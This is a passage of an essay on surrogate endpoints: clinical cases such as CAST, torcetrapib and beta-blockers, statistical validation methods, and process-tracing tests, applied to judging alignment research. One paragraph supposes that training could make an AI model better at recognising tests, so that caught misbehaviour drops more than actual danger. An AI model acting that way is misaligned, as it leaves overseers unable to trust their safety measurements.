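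But a new drug won't fall exactly on the line. If it improves the marker by 2 points, the line predicts 1.1 extra months, with a 95% prediction interval from −1.1 to 3.3, so the drug could easily shorten life. If it improves the marker by 5 points, the interval runs from 1.7 to 6.1 months. The bottom of the interval reaches zero at about 3.1 points. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed this kind of figure as a practical measure of a surrogate's value. It is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a real benefit once the uncertainty of the prediction is included. A marker with a threshold that no plausible drug could reach is not much use, whatever its $R^2$. (This example treats the six results as exact, whereas a full analysis would allow for the error in each trial.)

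The $R^2$ is also uncertain because it is estimated from only six trials. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments for the public health system, is unusual in setting numerical standards. It treats the evidence for a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85 (Weir and Taylor 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). The correlation in the invented example is 0.94, but its lower limit is about 0.56 by a standard approximation.

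On the two real data sets, the method gave clearer answers than the proportion explained did. For ovarian cancer, time to progression had an $R^2$ of about 0.94 across trials and 0.89 within patients, so Buyse and colleagues accepted it as a surrogate for survival. But they had only four trials and had to treat each centre in the two larger ones as a separate trial, and some centres had as few as two patients. The time saved would also be modest, because most patients died within a year of the cancer progressing.

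In the eye disease trial, the surrogate was a patient's change in vision after six months and the outcome was the change after twelve. Although these measures are similar, $R^2$ was only 0.69 across centres and 0.48 within patients, and Buyse and colleagues rejected the surrogate.

A good surrogate can save a lot of time. In HER2-positive early breast cancer, relapse-free survival had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85 with overall survival across eight trials. It took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Buyse and colleagues estimate that the surrogate might halve the time before researchers can analyse a trial.

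### How a better marker can go with a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a marker that is correlated with better outcomes and still harm the people who take it. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, proved that it can happen only if at least one of three things is true.

The treatment may cause harm in ways that don't involve the marker. Suppose a drug's effect on the marker prevents three deaths among a hundred patients, but its side effects cause five. The drug causes two more deaths than it prevents, even though everything people believed about the marker was correct.

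Or the link between marker and outcome may be due to confounding, where another factor affects both. Suppose a high level of some blood protein is slightly harmful, but healthy people tend to have more of it. People with high levels will then live longer on average, even though a drug that raises the level will shorten lives.

The last possibility is that the treatment improves the marker in people whose survival doesn't depend on it. Suppose the marker has no effect on survival in 80 out of 100 patients, and a drug raises it by 10 points in all of them. In the other 20, a higher marker improves survival, but the drug lowers it by 10 points. The average marker rises by 6 points while survival gets worse in those 20 patients, even though the drug has no other side effect and there is no confounding.

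The breast cancer measure at the start of this section is a milder case, because the treatments that improved it mostly failed to bring a predictable benefit rather than causing harm. Buyse and colleagues add that a surrogate may also fail because doctors act on it. If a patient's cancer hasn't disappeared by the time of surgery, the doctor may prescribe a more aggressive treatment afterwards. When that works, patients who started on the less effective drug catch up, and the survival figures no longer show a difference between the drugs. This can happen even if the measure was originally a perfect surrogate.

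Better follow-on treatments may have weakened a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer, a case Buyse and colleagues use to illustrate this effect. In ten older trials, from a period when patients whose cancer had progressed had few other treatments to try, the time patients lived without progression had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.98 with survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the $R^2$ was 0.46. The older result may have been accurate when researchers published it.

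### Carrying a surrogate over to a new treatment

Using a surrogate to judge a new treatment is always an extrapolation from older ones, and a strong past record doesn't prevent it from misleading. One checklist that statisticians have proposed for this step has five conditions:

1. The time saved is worth the extra patients. A prediction is less precise than an observation, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more patients to estimate the effect on the outcome equally well.
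2. The past trials can tell strong treatments from weak ones. The spread of predicted benefits across those trials should be wider than the prediction interval for a typical one.
3. The new treatment works by a similar biological mechanism to the old ones.
4. Patients will receive similar treatment after the marker result comes in.
5. There is little risk of serious side effects that appear only after that point.

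In the six-trial example, the predicted benefits span 4.7 months and the prediction interval in the middle of the range is 4.2 months wide. The marker therefore narrowly meets the condition about telling treatments apart. (The checklist's own formula uses a line through zero, so that a drug with no effect on the marker has a predicted benefit of zero.)

The conditions about mechanism, follow-on treatment and side effects are harder to check, because no calculation from past trials can settle them. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, warn against assuming that a measure that is reliable for chemotherapy is also reliable for checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. The new drugs work differently, so they may affect survival in ways that the older trials never tested. Late side effects are an even more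 basic problem, because if a trial stops as soon as the marker result is in, researchers won't see any harm that takes longer to appear. They have to judge that risk from what they know about the drug.

This makes surrogates least reliable for the treatments that differ most from earlier ones. A company with a slightly improved version of an existing drug can rely on a long record, but that record is weaker evidence for an entirely new kind of drug, even though the company developing it may have more to gain from an early answer.

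### What do regulators accept?

Regulators often accept surrogates on much weaker evidence than these methods call for. Weir and Taylor describe a review of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. For 61%, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. The correlation was low for another 16% and consistently high for only 5%. In many cases perhaps nobody had checked for a correlation, so the lack of a documented one doesn't show that the surrogate was bad.

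When someone does check, the results are not very reassuring. In *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022) looked for every analysis of a cancer surrogate that the FDA itself had published from 2005 to 2022. They found 15, none from before 2014. Only one, which covered eight trials of chemotherapy for acute myeloid leukaemia, reported a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival. The surrogate was survival without a relapse or other such event, and the correlation was 0.93. With only eight trials, the lower limit of that correlation is about 0.65, by the same approximation as before.

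Five of the 15 analyses compared patients without comparing treatments across trials, so they couldn't answer the regulator's question. Thirteen used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA, which Walia and colleagues say often have the most favourable results. The surrogate the FDA examined most often was progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. Walia and colleagues describe its trial-level correlation with survival as weak or nonexistent in all six analyses that measured it. This is slightly overstated, because one of the six, in lung cancer, found a correlation of 0.83, which is medium on their scale. The other five ranged from 0.27 to 0.51.

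Less seems to be known about surrogates outside cancer. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the table doesn't include the strength of the evidence for any of them, and that drug companies use it as a guide when they design trials. The memo also cites an evaluation of surrogates used to approve drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer, which found that most lacked strong evidence of an association with patient outcomes. Once a regulator has accepted a surrogate, a company has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit it, so the federation wants public agencies to fund such studies.

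The quality of a surrogate can vary a good deal even within one disease. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) grades the evidence for surrogates in colorectal cancer. Its scoring system covers data quality, patient similarity, consistency of definitions and number of trials. It gives up to eight points for association across trials but at most two for association within patients. The researchers found 18 published articles with 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival.

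| Surrogate in colorectal cancer | Stage of disease | Median trial-level $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a relapse after treatment | Stage II or III | 0.92 |
| Survival without the cancer progressing | Metastatic | 0.55 |
| Tumour shrinkage | Metastatic | 0.33 |

Only relapse-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence. It is also the measure closest to the outcome, since it counts both deaths and relapses. Tumour shrinkage can be measured much sooner but predicts the outcome much less well. This evidence covers only one disease, and the eye trial suggests that a measure close to the outcome isn't guaranteed to predict it.

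Weak surrogates matter more because their errors don't seem to be random. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 randomised trials in leading medical journals. Of the trials with surrogates as their main measure, 62% reported a positive effect, compared with 37% of those that measured outcomes important to patients. The effects on surrogates were also 28% to 48% larger on average. Some of this gap could arise because researchers test different kinds of treatment in the two sorts of trial. Still, anyone who takes a surrogate result at face value will probably overestimate how much the treatment helps patients.

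There can be good reasons to accept a doubtful surrogate. The FDA began accelerated approvals in 1992, in response to AIDS, for serious illnesses where patients could not wait for long trials. It requires companies to confirm the benefit afterwards. For example, it accepts the disappearance of breast cancer before surgery as a measure for accelerated approval, but requires evidence on long-term outcomes for full approval. Buyse and colleagues consider this position statistically ambiguous but clinically defensible. This approach depends on the later trial taking place and on the regulator acting if the result is bad.

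### Combining several early measures

Economists may have to wait even longer than medical researchers, since a job-training programme can affect people's earnings for the rest of their careers. A single early measure is unlikely to reflect everything such a programme does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

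The method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that has recorded who received the treatment and their early measures $S$, but not yet the late outcome $Y$. The other contains people whose early measures and late outcomes are both on record, though they may never have been in an experiment. The researcher uses the second set to predict the outcome from the early measures and from background characteristics $X$ such as age:

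$$h(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X].$$

The surrogate index is a prediction of each person's long-term outcome from early measures. The researcher calculates it for everyone in the experiment, then estimates the long-term effect by subtracting the control group's average index from the treated group's.

Suppose that, in past records, each extra quarter of work during the first eighteen months is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of having a job years later, and each extra \$1,000 of quarterly earnings with another 3 points. If a programme raises early work by half a quarter on average and quarterly earnings by \$500, its predicted long-term effect is $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$ percentage points.

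Athey and colleagues tested the approach on a multi-site job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They found that employment during the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller than with the full nine-year data, which would otherwise require more than twice as many participants. The six-quarter estimate is more precise because it leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early measures. This is an advantage only if the programme doesn't cause any of those changes.

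This is Prentice's condition again, applied to a group of measures instead of one. Once the researcher knows someone's early results, knowing whether that person was in the programme must not help predict the late outcome. Including more measures makes this more plausible, because each may pick up a different part of the effect. But the condition could still fail if, for example, a programme only paid employers to keep people on for six quarters. Early employment would rise sharply and the index would predict a lasting benefit, but the benefit might end when the payments did.

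The link between early and late results must also be the same in both sets of data. Records from a boom could mislead someone evaluating a programme in a recession. Even within one set of records, a hidden cause may affect both early and late results. For example, able people tend to earn more throughout their careers, so the records may exaggerate the lasting value of a programme that raises early earnings without making anyone more able.

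Athey and colleagues calculate how much bias such failures would cause, and suggest checking the assumptions against later results as these arrive. For example, a researcher with an index based on the first six quarters can see whether it correctly predicted the effect in year three. An error there would be a clear warning, though the prediction for year nine could still be wrong even if the one for year three was right. Other economists have since compared the method's estimates with the measured results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low, perhaps because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped. The method therefore seems useful for getting a rough answer early, but averaging its estimates across programmes wouldn't remove the bias.

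### Every method needs past cases

All of these methods require cases in which both the early measure and the outcome are known. The two-level method requires many of them. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues where trials differed only slightly from one another, their main model produced a usable estimate in 98% of runs with 50 trials, but in only 44% of runs with 10. The surrogate index doesn't require past experiments, but it still requires data on people whose long-term outcomes were recorded.

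Alignment researchers have no such cases for highly capable systems. The equivalent of one past trial would be a safety method that developers had applied to a highly capable system, an early measurement of its effect, and reliable knowledge of whether the system turned out to be safe. Researchers would need many of these, including some in which the method failed, before they could calculate a trial-level $R^2$ or a threshold effect for an alignment indicator at that level of capability. They can gather cases from weaker systems, but to apply the resulting surrogate to highly capable ones, they would have to argue that the mechanism is similar and that no serious harm appears late.

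Weir and Taylor describe three levels of evidence for surrogates. The strongest comes from randomised trials in which treatments changed both the surrogate and the outcome, and the next from studies in which the two are only correlated. The weakest is a plausible biological account of why the surrogate should matter, without data on how the two are related. For highly capable AI systems, the case for any indicator currently has to rest on a plausible account without such data. Such accounts still have some value, and Prentice thought that researchers would typically need one even when they had the data.

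## How have early markers misled doctors?

Doctors have often had a plausible explanation for why an early marker should matter, and several of these explanations proved wrong when researchers counted deaths. For example, heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, so it seemed sensible to give them drugs that suppress the extra beats.

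The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. Its researchers recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They gave these patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable monitor to see whether the extra beats went away. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only those 1,727, who had all had a good result on the marker, entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

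*Preliminary report* (1989) reported that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped giving them. A doctor with twenty patients on the drugs would have seen about one extra death in ten months, and could easily have attributed it to the original heart disease.

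The final report on these two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 deaths in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups to abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. But the groups did not differ in fainting, new heart attacks or non-fatal rhythm problems, so anyone tracking only those would have missed the danger. The investigators could not explain the deaths. One common theory is that the drugs, which slow electrical signals in the heart, become dangerous when part of the muscle is short of blood. Extra beats may also be mostly a sign of a damaged heart, so that suppressing them does little good. The trial can't show whether this is true, because the harm would have hidden a small benefit.

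A historical table from the National Academies lists CAST as the first study in which doctors successfully treated a marker and patients did worse. Within a few years, cardiologists rarely relied on markers, and large trials that measured patient outcomes became normal. Other specialties couldn't afford such trials and kept arguing for the use of markers.

### Better cholesterol and blood sugar

People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) gave 15,067 high-risk patients a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting torcetrapib.

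After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. Both changes suggested there would be fewer heart attacks. But the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 25% higher than with the standard drug alone (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%), and the death rate was 58% higher (14% to 119%). The researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but NEJM Clinician reports that they stopped after a median of 550 days.

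Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), a summary of the conference presentation. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that higher blood pressure caused the deaths, but it doesn't rule it out, because chance didn't decide whose pressure would rise, and patients with the weakest hearts may have been least able to raise it. Barter and colleagues also found more deaths among patients with large falls in potassium, which fits the aldosterone explanation, although they only looked for this pattern after the trial. They thought that blocking CETP might itself be harmful.

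Later drugs of the same type help to separate these explanations. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third without torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, but in the dal-OUTCOMES trial (2012), with nearly 16,000 patients, it made no difference to cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled HDL. In the REVEAL trial (2017), with over 30,000 patients, it reduced major coronary events by 9%, and the investigators thought its effect on other kinds of cholesterol could explain this. So blocking CETP doesn't seem dangerous in itself, and torcetrapib probably did harm in some other way. But HDL still looked like a poor marker, since raising it seemed to do little for patients even without torcetrapib's side effect.

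The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a more disputed case. Regulators approved it in the US in 1999 and in Europe in 2000 because short trials showed that it lowered blood glucose. In 2007 a meta-analysis of 42 trials linked it to 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) then reported the final results of RECORD, a trial designed to measure cardiovascular harm. The trial randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone plus one older diabetes drug or to two older drugs, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years.

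The two groups in RECORD went into hospital or died from cardiovascular causes at almost the same rate. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), where 1 means no difference. However, Healio (2009) reports 61 cases of heart failure with rosiglitazone against 29 without it, a hazard ratio of 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27), and more patients with broken bones (185 against 118). Drugs of this class make the body retain fluid, which strains the heart. RECORD shows that two ways of lowering glucose can have quite different consequences, but it can't show whether lowering glucose protects the heart, because everyone in the trial was taking drugs that lower it.

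Europe withdrew rosiglitazone in 2010 and the US restricted it. The FDA lifted its prescribing restrictions in 2013, saying that RECORD did not confirm the heart attack signal (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). But RECORD recorded too few heart attacks to provide much evidence either way. Its hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes the 43% increase from the meta-analysis. By a rough calculation, that result is only about 1.7 times as probable if the drug has no effect on heart attacks as if it raises the risk by 43%. Rosiglitazone is therefore a good example of a drug that improved a marker while doubling the rate of heart failure, but it is unclear whether it also caused heart attacks.

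### A result that shrank when others repeated it

Bevacizumab, an antibody, stops tumours from growing new blood vessels. In the E2100 trial, 722 patients with advanced breast cancer received chemotherapy with or without it. The drug doubled the median time before the cancer got worse, from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median survival was 25.2 months without the drug and 26.7 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008 because the drug delayed the cancer's progression.

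*An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* (Schnog, Samson and colleagues, 2021) reports that further trials did not confirm the size of that delay. These trials found a delay of about three months at most, no improvement in survival, and more side effects. The FDA revoked the approval in 2011. The first trial had made the effect on the marker look larger than it usually is, and even the real effect didn't make patients live detectably longer. Waiting for a second trial of the same marker could have helped an evaluator with the first problem, but not with the other.

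Schnog and colleagues cite an estimate that measuring progression instead of survival saves a median of only about 11 months. They also note that 117 of 120 FDA cancer approvals between 2014 and 2019 rested on a single randomised trial. A single trial can mislead even when it measures survival directly. The FDA approved olaratumab for sarcomas, a group of cancers, after a small early trial found a large gain in survival, but a larger trial later found none.

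Marker results may often shrink in this way. Wallach, Ciani and colleagues, in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, matched the trials behind FDA approvals with later trials of the same drug and marker. For yes-or-no markers, such as whether a tumour responded, the original trials' odds ratios were 1.5 times as favourable on average (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.23). Markers measured on a continuous scale, such as a blood test, showed no difference. A natural explanation is that drugs get approved partly because a trial happened to go well, so a repeat will usually go less well. But the comparison for yes-or-no markers had only 12 pairs of trials, and it isn't obvious why the same thing wouldn't happen with continuous markers.

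Surrogates may also exaggerate the benefit to patients. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (2013), the source of the figures from 185 trials in the previous section, found that trials with a surrogate as their main measure reported effects 46% larger than those that measured outcomes important to patients. This ratio of odds ratios, 1.46, is adjusted for other differences between the trials and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 2.04. If a typical trial of patient outcomes found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2, a similar surrogate trial would report about 1.75.

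*Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an overestimate of more than 40%. That is a reasonable warning, but the comparison didn't measure how far a surrogate exaggerated the benefit of any particular drug, and the lower limit of 1.05 means the true gap could be small. Of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, 17% used a surrogate as their main measure, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid.

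### Patients who gained while the marker did not

An evaluator who therefore discounted every good marker result would make mistakes in the other direction. In chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, white blood cells can't make enough superoxide, a chemical that helps them kill bacteria, so patients get repeated dangerous infections. In a small early study, *Partial correction of the phagocyte defect*, interferon gamma increased superoxide production five- to tenfold, and the cells killed more bacteria. This seemed to show how the drug would work and what to measure.

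*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) randomised 128 patients to injections of interferon gamma or a placebo for up to a year. Fourteen of the 63 patients on interferon had serious infections, against 30 of the 65 on placebo. There were 20 serious infections on interferon and 56 on placebo, including repeat infections. Yet superoxide production did not change significantly. If the researchers had run a shorter trial with superoxide as the main measure, they would probably have concluded that the drug didn't work.

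Suppose an evaluator initially gave interferon even odds of helping. Based on the early study, the evaluator might have estimated a 90% chance that superoxide would rise if the drug worked and a 5% chance if it didn't. No rise would then have cut the probability that the drug worked to about 10%. The calculation is correct, but the 90% estimate was far too high. It came from a theory about how the drug worked, which was based on a few patients, some of whom had an unusual variant of the disease.

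More than thirty years later, it is still not fully clear how the drug works. Ambruso, Briones and colleagues (2025), in *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function*, tested white blood cells from nine patients before and after four doses. In six patients the cells became better at killing bacteria, but the improvement was unrelated to how much superoxide they made. The drug also made genes involved in other defences more active and raised levels of nitric oxide, which may help kill bacteria too. Statisticians who retell the 1991 trial often say that bacterial killing did not change either. The newer study is small and had no placebo group, but it suggests that a test of killing might have detected the benefit in many patients.

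Still, Ambruso and colleagues cite a study of 227 patients in which those who made more superoxide lived longer. Like the measure of remaining breast cancer in the previous section, superoxide can help a doctor judge who is most at risk without showing whether a treatment is helping.

Measuring heart function soon after treatment began could have misled doctors about milrinone, a drug for heart failure. A failing heart pumps too little blood, and the body responds by releasing adrenaline-like hormones that make the heart work harder. Milrinone stimulates the heart in a similar way, and patients' hearts pumped better soon after they started taking it. In the PROMISE trial (1991), researchers gave milrinone or a placebo to 1,088 patients with severe heart failure. After a median of about six months, 30% of those on milrinone had died, compared with 24% on placebo. The death rate was 28% higher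 with the drug (95% confidence interval 1% to 61%).

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of stress hormones such as adrenaline on the heart, so at first they can make it pump less well. For years doctors considered them dangerous in heart failure. Hall and colleagues (1995) took repeated ultrasound scans of patients starting the beta-blocker metoprolol and found that pumping got worse on the first day but had improved by the third month. In the MERIT-HF trial (1999), which followed patients for an average of one year, 145 of 1,990 patients on metoprolol died, against 217 of 2,001 on placebo. The death rate was 34% lower with the drug (95% confidence interval 19% to 47%).

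Comparing the two drugs by how well the heart pumped in the first few days would have ranked the worse one higher. The usual explanation is that constant stimulation damages heart muscle over months, while protection from it lets the muscle recover. Doctors now start beta-blockers at a low dose and raise it over several weeks, which makes the early deterioration milder. Pumping did eventually improve in the patients on beta-blockers, so the marker had some value, but the first reading was misleading.

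Ezetimibe lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking cholesterol absorption in the gut. In the ENHANCE trial (2008), 720 people with inherited high cholesterol took a statin with either ezetimibe or a placebo for two years. Ezetimibe reduced LDL by a further 16.5 percentage points. But the trial's main measure, the thickness of the artery wall in the neck, increased by 0.011 mm with ezetimibe and 0.006 mm without it, which was not a significant difference. Some cardiologists argued that doctors should use the drug only as a last resort.

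IMPROVE-IT (2015) tested ezetimibe in 18,144 patients who had recently been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina. Over seven years, 32.7% of those on a statin and ezetimibe died from cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 34.7% of those on a statin alone. The hazard ratio was 0.936 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99), about what earlier statin trials would predict from the extra reduction in LDL. Overall death rates did not differ. LDL was therefore the better guide, and the artery scans had missed a real but small benefit. Many patients in ENHANCE had already taken statins for years and had fairly normal artery walls, so there may have been little thickening left to prevent.

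### The same faults can cause either error

In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave four reasons why surrogates fail, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces. The marker may play no part in causing the disease, or the treatment may have unrelated side effects. These two reasons are close to VanderWeele's conditions for the surrogate paradox. The other two are that the disease may have several causes, of which the treatment affects only the one that involves the marker, and that the treatment may work in a way that the marker reflects barely or not at all. Heart failure adds the problem of timing, which isn't on their list.

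| Fault | Marker improves without a benefit | Benefit without an early improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment also acts by another route | Torcetrapib, rosiglitazone | Interferon gamma |
| The marker doesn't drive the disease | HDL cholesterol, perhaps extra heartbeats | – |
| The reading comes too early | Milrinone | Beta-blockers |
| The measurement is too insensitive | – | Ezetimibe and artery-wall thickness |

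If a treatment also affects the outcome in a way the marker doesn't capture, the marker will overstate the treatment's benefit when that effect is harmful and understate it when the effect is helpful. Reducing every result by a fixed 40% wouldn't correct for this. Torcetrapib would look slightly less promising but still beneficial, and interferon's benefit would still be underestimated. An evaluator needs to consider how else the treatment could affect the outcome, and CAST shows that even the people running a trial may not know.

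The same question applies to alignment. A training method might lower the rate at which researchers catch a model misbehaving, partly by making the model better at recognising tests. That rate would then fall by more than the danger did. A method could also make a model safer in a way that no current test measures, and its supporters would have little evidence of the improvement.

### Markers that have held up

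Some markers have a much better record. Regulators in the US and Europe license HIV drugs by their effect on viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The virus causes the disease by destroying immune cells, and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so viral load should reflect a large part of any benefit. Patient outcomes also supported the marker early on. In the ACTG 320 trial (1997), researchers added indinavir to the treatment of half of 1,156 patients. Viral load fell much further in those patients, and 6% of them developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others.

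The number of CD4 immune cells, an earlier HIV marker, was less reliable than viral load. A 1993 analysis in the National Academies' table found that the CD4 count captured only part of the effect of the drug zidovudine and failed Prentice's criterion. CD4 cells are also part of the disease process, so being part of it isn't enough to make a marker reliable. Viral load measures the virus, which the drugs attack, while the CD4 count measures a later step in the disease and can miss other ways the virus or the drug affects the patient.

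The evidence for blood pressure is broader. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) combined 123 trials with about 614,000 participants and found that each 10-point reduction in systolic pressure lowered the rate of major cardiovascular events by 20% and deaths by 13%. The trials covered several kinds of drug that lower blood pressure in different ways, so a side effect peculiar to one kind is unlikely to produce the same pattern in all of them. When researchers designed CAST, they had no comparable evidence that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. By Ettehad's figure, the rise in blood pressure with torcetrapib would account for about 13% more events, roughly half the excess in that trial.

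Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani (2017), in *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, also regard blood pressure, and eye pressure for glaucoma, as well-established markers. They have considerable doubts about others in common use, including bone density and glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months.

Even blood pressure can mislead doctors when they use it to judge a new class of drug. ALLHAT, an American trial, compared doxazosin with an older diuretic in about 24,000 people with high blood pressure. Doxazosin controlled blood pressure nearly as well, but patients taking it developed heart failure at about twice the rate, and in 2000 the researchers stopped the doxazosin part of the trial. A regulator with only the blood pressure readings would have thought the drugs almost equivalent. One possible reason for the difference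 is that the diuretic removes excess fluid, which prevents heart failure in a way that blood pressure readings don't fully reflect.

### The famous failures are a selected sample

These cases show how markers can fail, but not how often. Textbooks repeat CAST and torcetrapib because the results were shocking, while trials that confirm what everyone expected from a marker get much less attention. The studies of whole groups of surrogates in the previous section are a better guide to how common such failures are, although they also leave out surrogates that nobody has checked.

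Cases where a marker misses a real benefit are probably even harder to count, because companies often drop a drug that doesn't improve its marker, and then nobody runs the trial that could have shown the benefit. Interferon's benefit was found because its trial counted infections from the start. Ezetimibe was already on sale, and IMPROVE-IT was under way, before the results of the artery scans were known. The use of beta-blockers for heart failure depended on a small group of doctors in Gothenburg, who reported in 1975 that seven patients had improved on them. Twenty-four years later, MERIT-HF confirmed that the beta-blocker metoprolol saved lives.

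## Can a theory of change show progress before the outcome arrives?

The doctors in these cases usually had an account of how a drug would help, but they measured only one step in it. Evaluators of social programmes often try to check the whole account. They write a theory of change, which sets out each step by which a programme is supposed to produce its outcome and what must be true for one step to lead to the next.

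Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, argued in a 1995 essay on community programmes that every programme rests on a theory of change, even if the staff have never stated it or disagree about what it is. In one of her examples, teachers visit pupils' homes to improve the pupils' reading. The visits might work because teachers learn about a child's life and adapt their lessons, or because parents learn what the school expects and help with homework. If parents are no more likely to help with homework after a term of visits, an evaluator can rule out the second explanation long before reading scores are available.

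A programme can fail because its theory is wrong or because nobody carried it out properly, and Weiss wanted evaluators to tell these apart. If the teachers made few visits, poor reading scores are little evidence about whether visits help. If they made every visit and parents helped more with homework, but reading didn't improve, the theory is probably wrong.

John Mayne, who worked for Canada's auditor general, developed a method called contribution analysis for programmes that have no control group. In the version he published in 2008, the evaluator:

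1. sets out the causal question, including what else could have produced the outcome;
2. develops the theory of change and identifies the risks to it;
3. gathers the existing evidence for each step;
4. assembles an account of what the programme contributed and looks for its weak links;
5. collects more evidence about those links;
6. revises the account.

Mayne thought an evaluator could reasonably give a programme some credit if staff had carried it out, the expected steps had followed, and other influences didn't explain the result. This falls short of proof even for a finished programme. In a long-horizon alignment agenda, the last steps haven't happened, so the evaluator can check only the early ones. Completing an easy early step shouldn't change the overall estimate much. If an agenda has a 10% chance of working and its first step had a 90% chance of success, completing that step raises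 the agenda's chance only to about 11%.

### Four kinds of test

Contribution analysis gives no measure of how much a missing piece of evidence should count. Political scientists have terms for this in process tracing, the close study of how one event, such as a war, came about. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera described four tests, which are easiest to understand through the example of a murder suspect.

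Whether a murder suspect was in the city that day is a hoop test. A suspect who was elsewhere is cleared, but being there proves little because many innocent people were there too. A witness who saw the suspect holding a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but the lack of such a witness hardly helps the suspect, because most murderers aren't seen that way. Clear footage from a camera covering the scene is doubly decisive, because it incriminates the person it shows and clears everyone else. Whether the suspect had quarreled with the victim is a straw in the wind, because either answer shifts suspicion only slightly.

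Each test has two likelihood ratios, one for finding the evidence and one for not finding it. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if the evidence appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
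| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

If an agenda starts with a 20% chance of working, the absence of a smoking gun lowers that to 15%, while failing the hoop test lowers it to 2%. The absence of a result multiplies the odds that the agenda works by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, where $s$ and $f$ are again the chances of a result from a working and a failing agenda. This ratio can't be lower than $1-s$, so the absence of a result can cut the odds to a tenth only if $s$ is at least 0.9. A test is a hoop test when a working agenda would almost certainly have produced the result by then, and a doubly decisive test is both a hoop test and a smoking gun. If a working agenda had only a 30% chance of producing the result, its absence can't reduce the odds by more than 30%.

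For a missing result to count heavily against an agenda, $s$ must be high and failing agendas must miss the result fairly often. Almost any funded team can publish a paper within three years, so a team that publishes nothing has probably had some practical problem unrelated to its theory. Weak tests can also add up. If none of five independent straw-in-the-wind results appears, the odds that the agenda works are multiplied by about 0.13. Together the five form a hoop test, because a working agenda would produce at least one of them 99% of the time. But early results from one team are rarely independent, so the true effect will usually be smaller.

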